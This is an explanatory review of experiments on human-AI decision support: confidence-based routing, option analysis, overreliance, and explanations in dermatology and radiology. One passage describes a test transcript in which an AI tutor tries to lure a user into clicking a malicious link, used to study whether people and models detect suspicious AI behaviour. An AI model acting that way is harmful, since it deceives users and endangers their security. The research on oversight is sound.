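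But a highly accurate AI weakens the case for asking people at all. With the rates in the table, the AI alone would do better than either aided group once it was right more than about 76% of the time in the DeepMind setting, or 73% in the earlier one. On accuracy alone, a verdict with reasons would be the best of the three choices only if the AI's accuracy fell within a range of two or three percentage points. This assumes that people's rates stay fixed as the AI improves, which is unlikely, and it applies to individual raters rather than majority votes. In the earlier experiment, the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 73% and 74% for the people it was helping.

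Practice also removed the advantage of quotations over working unaided. In the last wave of the DeepMind study, with about 470 people per group, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, but the complete output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

### Sending each case to the AI or to a person

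The 280 sentences were a separate set because Jain and colleagues were also testing *confidence-based routing*, which they call hybridization. The AI decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest. This differs from decision support because the AI decides most cases alone.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it was the confidence score. The threshold was 62%, so with 33 outputs, the AI's verdict stood if at least 21 agreed (64%). Otherwise, the sentence went to people.

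This method works only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. Here, the majority vote of several unaided raters was more accurate by about 11 percentage points. The AI handled the other 1,638 sentences and was right on about 92% of them. Combined accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone (p = .012), or about 30 more correct sentences out of 1,918. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new material.

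When raters had the quotations, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Jain and colleagues present this as a significant gain over the 89.3% from routing to unaided people, but the comparison is unfair. The lower figure came from the first wave of raters, and the higher one from a later experiment open to people who had already taken part. In the last wave, when aided and unaided groups worked at the same time, routing reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them. Practice probably accounts for much of the earlier gain. Routing itself still helped, since both figures were well above the AI's 87.7%.

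### The follow-up on a wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included factual questions, long reading passages, expert science questions, logic puzzles, and transcripts in which participants judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study, also directed this one, so it is an extension by some of the same people and not an independent check.

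The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 420 people who provided the "unaided" answers could still use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI. The researchers left out one set of 300 factual questions because the AI had answered nearly all of them correctly. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and tested the method on the other 952.

The AI alone scored 68.9% on those items, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best routing method scored 69.3%. Routing's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone amounts to four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is compatible with a small benefit or none.

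People were right and the AI wrong on 85 items, or 8.9% of the total. A perfect method that sent exactly those items to people would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The actual method sent people only nine of the 85. Its net gain was four items, so it must also have sent people five that the AI had right and people got wrong. The AI often assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, and even the best confidence threshold chosen with hindsight would have reached only 69.5% accuracy.

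In the DeepMind study, people outperformed the AI where its confidence was low. But on 122 low-confidence test items in the follow-up, a majority vote of people scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. Many questions that the AI was unsure about were just as hard for people, so routing them to people helped little. On the web-based factual questions, which were closer to the DeepMind task, routing raised accuracy slightly, from 86.7% to 88.3%, or three items out of 180.

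Confidence was least useful for the suspicious transcripts, where it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. But people and the AI made different mistakes on them. In one set, people noticed attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI noticed suspicious links that people missed. Routing these transcripts by type of threat might work better than routing them by confidence, but the researchers did not test this.

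### Showing two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the low-confidence items. In one, 46 participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, so combining several people's answers could have produced part of the same gain without the suggestions.

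| Individual accuracy | Unaided | Two candidate answers | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 items the AI had right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| 76 items the AI had wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (–2.2 to 12.7) |

The researchers call this pattern overreliance because the help made a significant difference only when the AI was right. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. But accuracy on the wrong items did not fall below the unaided level, which is the test for overreliance that Jain and colleagues used. The two intervals also overlap, so the data do not firmly establish that the help worked better when the AI was right. Two candidate answers seem to have helped people accept correct suggestions but given them little or no help in spotting wrong ones.

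The suggestions worked best when they reduced the effort of checking an answer. After reading a long story, for example, a participant could take a suggested answer and look for the passage that supported it. On tedious problems, some people seem to have used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, and they tended to favour the first of the two suggestions even when the second was right. No group saw evidence without an answer, so the study does not show whether the DeepMind result for quotations extends to other tasks.

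### Dividing a question into subtasks

The other kind of help, *subtask delegation*, gives people parts of a question instead of the whole. GPT-5-mini divided each item into smaller questions, answered them, and gave each answer a confidence score. Participants had to supply their own answer wherever the score was below 0.8, and they could comment on the others. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, an item had about nine subtasks, and fewer than two went to a person.

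This is the only form of support in which the AI gives the final answer. The person gathers or checks facts for the AI, which is the reverse of using AI as a data-gatherer. The counts below use majority votes.

| Source of low-confidence items | Items | Right: people unaided | Right: AI alone | Right: subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-based factual questions | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Questions on long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
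| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Expert science questions | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Suspicious transcripts | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Delegation worked best on factual questions that required a chain of separate lookups, such as finding a year in one source and then finding who took office that year. People answered nearly half of the subtasks in those questions. Results also improved on long stories, but there the AI sent almost none of the subtasks to people, so the result is the same as that of the AI alone.

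The expert science questions required participants, who were not experts, to consider several constraints together. The AI sometimes answered every subtask with high confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion, and nobody was able to correct it. Participants' unaided score of six may also overstate their ability, since the correct option was always listed first and people chose the first option more often than on other tests.

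The failure on suspicious transcripts came from how the model divided the question into subtasks. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so participants could have answered all ten correctly without affecting the verdict.

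Xu and colleagues suggest that delegation carries less risk of overreliance because participants did not see the model's answers. But they also describe an interface that displayed the AI's proposed answer beside each subtask, which contradicts this explanation, so the claim needs a cleaner test. Without the 17 transcripts, delegation produced 36 correct answers out of 105, compared with 34 for unaided people and 32 for the AI. This difference is too small to show that delegation helps, even on the tasks that suit it better.

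## Showing the case for each option instead of a recommendation

Raters in the DeepMind experiment did no better with two opposing AI outputs than with no help, but option analysis was only one of the nine kinds of help in that study. Other researchers have tested option analysis more directly, with results that depend on how accurate the AI is and how much people can infer from the evidence about the answer it would have given.

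### A Recommender, an Analyzer and a Devil's Advocate

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied both the role of the AI and its accuracy. The 140 participants, recruited through Prolific, each sorted 20 short news paragraphs into business, entertainment or politics. People got about 80% right by themselves, compared with 90% for one AI and 65% for the other. The researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

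Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's help and gave a final answer. The Recommender named a category and highlighted the words that counted for and against it. The Analyzer highlighted words for and against all three categories and marked two of the categories as likely. The Devil's Advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's first answer, even when the AI's own prediction matched that answer, and suggested an alternative.

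| | AI right on 90% | AI right on 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender beat Analyzer (p < .001) and Devil's Advocate (p < .05) | Analyzer tended to lead, but significantly beat only Devil's Advocate (p < .001) |
| Errors when the AI was wrong | Fewer with Devil's Advocate than with Analyzer (p < .01) | Fewer with Analyzer (p < .001) and Devil's Advocate (p < .05) than with Recommender |
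| Errors when the AI was right | Fewer with Recommender than with Analyzer (p < .01) and Devil's Advocate (p < .001) | More with Devil's Advocate |

The Recommender was clearly the best choice with the accurate AI. It lost that advantage with the weaker AI, but the experiment does not establish that the Analyzer was better. We would expect this pattern if the crossover accuracy, calculated in a later section, were between 65% and 90%.

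Each group had only a little over 20 people, which Ma and colleagues name as their main limitation. The accurate AI was wrong on just two of the 20 paragraphs, so the results for its errors depend on very few items. The two AIs were different models, so they differed in which words they highlighted as well as in accuracy.

The Devil's Advocate was at a disadvantage because it always presented arguments against participants' first answers, which were right about four times out of five. Participants were reluctant to keep using it at either level of AI accuracy. With the more accurate AI, they also rated it as more mentally demanding and more complex than the Analyzer, and they found it less helpful, trusted it less and were less satisfied with it than with the Recommender or the Analyzer. With the less accurate AI, the Analyzer got the best ratings, including for how free participants felt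 to make their own decisions.

### Miller's argument for evaluative AI

Miller bases his case for evaluative AI on how people reason when something needs explaining. A doctor who sees a puzzling symptom thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the one that fits best. He also draws on work by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to narrow the options and then examine the rest one by one.

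When software recommends a diagnosis, the doctor has to judge whether its reasoning is sound as well as work out what is wrong with the patient. An explanation helps the doctor judge the reasoning, but it usually contains little that would help someone who suspects a different illness. Miller argues that recommending an answer and explaining it encourages people to fixate on that answer and takes away their control over which options to explore.

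He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who stayed open to every possibility did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI is meant to help people test their own hypotheses in this way.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. The asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working web application that does something similar with images of skin lesions.

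Miller recommends showing the case for each option in medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the design is unlikely to reduce mental effort. When he asked the audience at a talk which of his two imaginary friends they preferred, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster, who always gives an opinion. This is weak evidence about what people would use in practice. In experiments Miller cites, participants least liked the designs that best reduced overreliance.

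### A favourable test with house prices

Miller also worked on an early controlled test of the idea, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). In it, 302 people each judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. They saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

The evidence took the form of a number for each feature, called its *weight of evidence*:

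weight = log [ P(feature if the price is high) / P(feature if the price is not high) ]

The same formula applies to "low" and "medium". Suppose 40% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 10% of the others. The ratio is 4, so its logarithm, the weight, is positive, and good construction counts as evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts as evidence against a high price.

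One group saw the AI's answer and the weights for that answer. Another saw the same weights but not the answer they referred to. The option-analysis group saw the weights for all three answers and no recommendation.

| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer, answer hidden | Evidence for all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
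| Correct when the AI was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points, with almost no difference between people who saw evidence for one answer and people who saw it for all three. When the AI was right, people who saw evidence for all three answers were correct 17 points more often than those who saw a single set of weights and had to guess what it referred to. Option analysis still lowered accuracy by about seven points in these cases compared with the recommendation.

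The improvement in the *Brier score* needs a more cautious reading, because it means that people's confidence matched their results more closely, not necessarily that they gave more right answers. Le and colleagues define this score as the average squared gap between people's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, so a wrong answer given with 40% confidence (0.16) scores better than a right answer given with 50% confidence (0.25).

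People who reject a wrong recommendation can still answer wrongly, because two other price ranges remain. The study also had no unaided group, and using an AI that was wrong half the time put recommendations at a disadvantage.

### An independent test finds no benefit

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, added the missing unaided group. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that a person earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. Each participant judged four people and received £3, plus up to £6 for accurate estimates. The AI would have been right about 15 of the 20 people in the test set.

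The recommendation was a probability, such as 73%. The evidence, shown as bar charts and text, was a list of characteristics that pointed towards a higher or lower income. The "Evaluative AI" group had to click to see each side of the evidence, in keeping with Miller's view that people should control what they look at.

| | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41.3 |
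| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The score is the ordinary Brier score for a probability estimate, which would be 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. Evaluative AI came last, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = .154). Each person made only four judgments, so the scores varied a lot, and moderate benefit or harm remains possible. The AI scored 0.178, not much better than the unaided group, which left little room for any kind of help to improve on people's own estimates.

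Only 57 of the 91 people in the Evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, 92% of the unaided group mentioned at least one of the person's characteristics, compared with 55% of the Evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suggests that people in all the aided groups may have left some of the thinking to the AI. They may instead have mentioned characteristics less often because they could also write about the AI, as about half of the Evaluative AI group did.

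The income experiment tests only part of Miller's proposal. It offers two possible answers, so evidence for one is evidence against the other, and there are no further hypotheses to explore. Miller's skin tool would let a doctor compare several diagnoses, and his argument depends on the doctor having enough expertise to come up with a sensible one. The experiment does show that putting evidence behind a button is not enough to make people use it.

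### The same accuracy with different errors

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that overall accuracy would miss. They analysed data from 290 people in the UK who solved word puzzles. Each puzzle had 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and participants judged whether a given theme was present. The researchers prepared the AI help in advance with GPT-4 and set it to be right 70% of the time.

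They used *signal detection theory*, which measures separately how well people can distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence they require before saying yes. If 50 of 100 puzzles contain the theme, a strict player might find 30 of the themes and report 10 that aren't there, while a lenient player might find 40 and report 20 that aren't. Both are right on 70 puzzles, but the lenient player has twice as many false alarms and half as many misses.

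If *H* is the share of real themes a person finds and *F* is the share of absent themes they wrongly report, the two measures are:

sensitivity *d′* = Z(*H*) – Z(*F*)

criterion *c* = –½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Both players have a sensitivity of about 1.1, but the criterion is +0.29 for the strict player and –0.29 for the lenient one.

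Participants had ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it. The groups differed significantly in criterion, but not in accuracy or sensitivity.

| Form of support | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | –0.19 (p = .002) |
| Recommendation with explanation | –0.34 (p < .001) |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | –0.21 (p < .001) |
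| Exploring evidence without a recommendation | –0.09 (p = .137) |

People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. Tools for exploring alternatives did not remove this effect, much as quotations added to a verdict did not protect the fact-checking raters. The groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation also lowered their threshold further between training and testing.

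Benk and Miller conclude that option analysis keeps people's standards close to what they would be without AI. Their results support this fairly well when option analysis is compared with explained recommendations, but less well when it is compared with recommendations alone. The criterion changes for option analysis and recommendations alone differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06. If the groups were of similar size, that difference could easily be due to chance.

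A lower threshold isn't always harmful. The baseline criterion in the analysis was 1.16, which is very strict, so people missed far more themes than they reported ones that weren't there. Even the largest shift would leave them on the strict side. Whether the shift counts as a bias or a correction depends on which error is worse. In the researchers' example of a forensic analyst looking for suspects, a false alarm could lead to an innocent person being accused.

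The paper also reports that experts were as susceptible to the shift as novices. The experts were better at telling real themes from false ones but had much the same threshold. These experts were members of the public with more knowledge relevant to the puzzles, so the finding doesn't show how professional investigators would respond.

### Does hiding the recommendation hide the AI's answer?

In most of these designs, people can still work out which answer the AI favours. The Analyzer marked two of the three news categories as likely, which effectively ruled out the third. In the house-price experiment, people could find the AI's answer by adding up the bars for each price category. Le and colleagues explain that if all the options are equally likely to begin with, the AI's choice is the one with the highest total weight of evidence. Their data met this condition because they had balanced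 it to contain equal numbers of low, medium and high prices.

Some participants clearly reasoned this way. In a follow-up, 95 new participants explained their choices in writing. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". The evidence misled them in the same way a wrong recommendation would have.

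For another house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, and participants noticed. Some relied instead on the features of the house or their own sense of which mattered most. Option analysis seems most useful in cases like this, because a single recommendation would have hidden how close the decision was. It helps much less when the AI is confidently wrong.

A display that hid every clue to the AI's view by making an equally good case for every answer would not help people choose. They also need to be able to check the evidence. They can compare a quotation from an auditor's report with the report, but a bar on a chart showing that a house's location counts against a high price is a judgment by the AI. Someone who knows nothing about local prices has little choice but to accept it.

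Arguments for both sides may still help people who will learn the AI's answer anyway. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss each one with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. Reading these first gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

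### Doctors with several treatments to choose from

The strongest counter-evidence comes from intensive care. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians think aloud as they used various AI displays to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Different kinds of information influenced the doctors differently, for example by helping them resolve contradictions or consider alternatives. In a larger preregistered experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) then measured whether such displays improved decisions.

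In that experiment, 228 critical care physicians chose from 14 to 16 treatments for each of several complex cases. They saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one case without help. A panel of five specialists had rated every treatment in advance. The AI's advice was poor. Following every recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time.

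| What physicians saw | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

Showing a single recommendation worked significantly better than showing options to avoid (p = .002). It also did better than showing options to consider (p = .14) and than no AI (p = .077), but not significantly. One would expect a recommendation to do the most harm when the AI is weak, as it was here, but there was no sign of that.

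Physicians often used a poor recommendation as a starting point. Each treatment combined a decision about fluids with one about drugs that raise blood pressure, so a physician could accept one part and adjust the other. Compared with having no AI, physicians chose a treatment slightly different from the recommended one much less often when the advice was good, and tended to do so more often when it was poor. When the AI showed several options, they were drawn to the listed treatments whether the advice was good or bad. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

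The lists contained no arguments for or against each treatment, so this is not a direct test of evaluative AI. But it suggests that listing more options is no substitute for evidence about them. It also shows a limit of experiments with two or three possible answers, where a person can only accept or reject the AI's choice, not improve on it.

### The cost in time and effort

The effect on decision time varied between experiments. In the word-puzzle experiment, people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. In the income experiment, Evaluative AI added about ten seconds per case compared with a recommendation alone. In the house-price experiment, there was no measurable difference.

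The comparison groups explain much of this variation. People in the house-price experiment who saw a recommendation also had evidence to read. In the income experiment, the group with both a recommendation and evidence was the slowest. The extra time therefore seems to come mainly from reading the evidence, so a design that adds a full explanation to its recommendation may save no time over option analysis.

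The evidence on reported effort is less clear. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) predicts that evaluative AI will take more mental effort, but considers this worthwhile when decision makers are accountable and have time to explore the options. Kornowicz found no significant difference in reported workload, but participants judged only four cases, some without opening the evidence. Someone who weighs both sides of fifty cases a day might answer differently. In both the income and the puzzle experiments, the additional time did not measurably improve accuracy.

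## Recommendations with and without explanations in medicine and contest screening

Medical software usually gives a diagnosis, so its designers more often have to decide whether to explain the diagnosis than whether to withhold it. The results of two experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on how explanations affect physicians. Primary care physicians diagnosing skin diseases did best with the AI's prediction alone, while radiologists did best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. A third experiment, on screening entries to a health contest, suggests that explanations can make people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations without making them more accurate.

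### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues first reported the skin experiments in a December 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures here come from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main results for lay people.

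In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and a confidence percentage. Some saw nothing more, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

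Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. Most of the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half the images were melanomas, so the overall gain of 6.1 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. Participants would have done better still by copying the AI, which was right 83.3% of the time.

| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
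|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence alone | +8.6 points | –14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | –15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | –17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | –21.1 | +7.7 |

The forms of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = .035). The overall differences between the four displays were not significant.

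On these averages, adding a written explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 when the AI is wrong, so it improves total accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The explained prediction beats no help only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. If people's responses stayed the same, any AI accurate enough to help lay people would therefore help them slightly more with the explanation. The argument against explanations has to be based on the harm from particular errors, such as false reassurance about a melanoma, rather than on total accuracy.

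Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's principal investigators, says in Zewe's MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the model's errors hurt lay people more than its correct answers helped them. She attributes the overall improvement to the quality of the AI.

#### Why the written explanations misled people

The misleading explanations tended to apply real diagnostic criteria to features that were faint or only partly present, and seldom described features that were absent. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma and explained that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but a lay person has no way of knowing how much is normal.

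Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, with only fair to moderate agreement between them. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who read a written explanation did 11.7 points better than those who saw a poor heat map, and 9.2 points better than those who saw poorly chosen similar images. This means that people accepted weak written arguments that happened to support the right answer, so the result doesn't count in favour of written explanations. Zewe adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

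The AI's help raised lay people's confidence by only about 1.5% on average. More worryingly, when the AI was wrong, written explanations significantly weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy (p < .001). According to Zewe, people helped by a language model were more confident about their wrong answers.

### Primary care physicians and harder skin cases

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no patient history. Most of the images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on about 79% of the cases.

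Without help, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was about 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, which was the least helpful of the four displays.

Zewe reports that physicians performed best with the prediction alone. That ranking is correct, but the preprint's 95% confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation (p = .268). The experiment had eight conditions, four displays in two orders, so each had only about 19 physicians. There is no sign that explanations improved these physicians' accuracy, but the results are too uncertain to establish that they reduced it.

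#### Were the physicians resilient or just hard to influence?

Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by zero to about two points across the displays, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and were resilient to the AI's errors.

But a group that starts at 11.5% accuracy has little to lose. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores zero both times, the same as a physician who rejected the AI's suggestion and kept their own wrong diagnosis. Showing resilience would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, or testing them on cases they can usually solve.

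The physicians also made surprisingly little use of correct predictions. With AI help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time. Even if all of those successes came from cases the AI had right, the physicians put its correct diagnosis first in only about 42% of such cases. When all three of their diagnoses counted, accuracy rose from 16.1% without AI help to about 60% with it. Many seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without preferring it to their own. That is a reasonable way to treat an unfamiliar tool, but it means some of their apparent resilience to the AI's errors may have been reluctance to follow it at all.

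Written explanations made the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was .49, compared with .08 without AI. The benefit remained when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened the match in those cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians treated the written text with caution and so thought harder about the case, but the experiment did not test this.

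#### Showing the AI's answer first

About half the participants in each experiment gave their own answer before seeing the AI's output. The others saw the AI's output first, answered, and then reconsidered after it disappeared. By the end, both groups had received the same information, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The difference was half a point among lay people and two points among physicians.

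The order did seem to affect what Xu and colleagues call deference. They classed participants as deferential if all their correct answers were on cases where the AI was also right. Showing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share rose by 19 percentage points, or about four people in a group of 19. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the physicians' defences against AI errors.

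A serious problem with the measure is that it counts people as deferential if they cannot solve the cases that the AI gets wrong. If a physician ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly, and the AI made two or three errors in the 12 cases, the physician would miss all of those cases 69% to 78% of the time and count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before seeing the AI (65.8% compared with 72.5%). People who are worse at the task are more likely to miss the cases that the AI gets wrong, whether or not they follow its advice.

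Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI had no detectable effect on their final accuracy. The case for asking them to answer first also depends on a flawed measure and a small group of physicians, so it is weaker here than the coverage suggests.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), found a clear benefit from explanations. The participants were 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, typing their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. Each case consisted of one or two CT or MRI images and about 55 words on the patient.

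One group worked without AI, and the other three saw output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. The first of these three saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a *chain-of-thought* explanation.

| | Answer alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
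|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first item, 80% for any item | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, following the AI means choosing the first item.

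Step-by-step reasoning was the only form of help that raised accuracy significantly above the unaided level (p = .001). It beat the answer alone by 7.2 percentage points (p = .040) and the list by 9.7 points (p = .004). The abstract gives these gains as percentages, but they are all percentage points. The language model alone still outperformed every group of radiologists, so no format achieved complementarity.

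#### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw only the answer did so 25.0% of the time when its brief rationale was correct and 30.6% when it was not. The researchers argue that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right, but these figures do not support that when the comparison is with the answer alone.

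The radiologists' behaviour differed when the AI's diagnosis was right. The difference was small if the explanation was also correct (90.8% with the reasoning and 90.1% with the answer alone) but larger if the explanation was flawed (94.0% and 81.2%). So the radiologists, like the lay people judging moles, were more willing to accept a right answer when it came with a longer argument, even a faulty one.

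Better advice probably explains another part of the gain. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more case out of 20. If about 90% of radiologists accepted the correct answer and none would have solved the case without it, that case would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The true contribution was probably smaller, since some radiologists would have solved it anyway.

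Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still led to higher accuracy than the answer alone (p = .016). Another analysis kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the answer alone and 77.6% without AI support, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The researchers note that this selection leaves out the cases where AI support made more of a difference.

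The result also weakens under other adjustments. Adjusting for how long the radiologists took and how much text they read and wrote reduced the gain over no AI from 12.2 points to 4.6, and the lead over the answer alone to 2.5. This adjustment may be too strict, because a fuller explanation necessarily contains more text. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills, the paper describes the lead over the answer alone as just short of significance (7.0 points, p = .081). However, it gives the same figures for the comparison with no AI, so one of the two is probably an error.

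The "answer alone" averaged 63 words and often included a sentence or two of justification, while the step-by-step version averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with a long one at least as much as it compares an explanation with none.

#### Why the list did so badly

One case was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and with growths in her liver and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the eye. The step-by-step version diagnosed melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list, which did not include melanoma, began with metastatic carcinoma, followed by lymphoma, a non-cancerous inflammation, sarcoma and sarcoidosis.

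Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named possibilities makes physicians feel that the list is complete and stop looking for others. They cite earlier research in which people using *fault trees*, branching diagrams of a problem's possible causes, tended to overlook causes that the diagram left out. Physicians in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues were similarly drawn to listed treatments.

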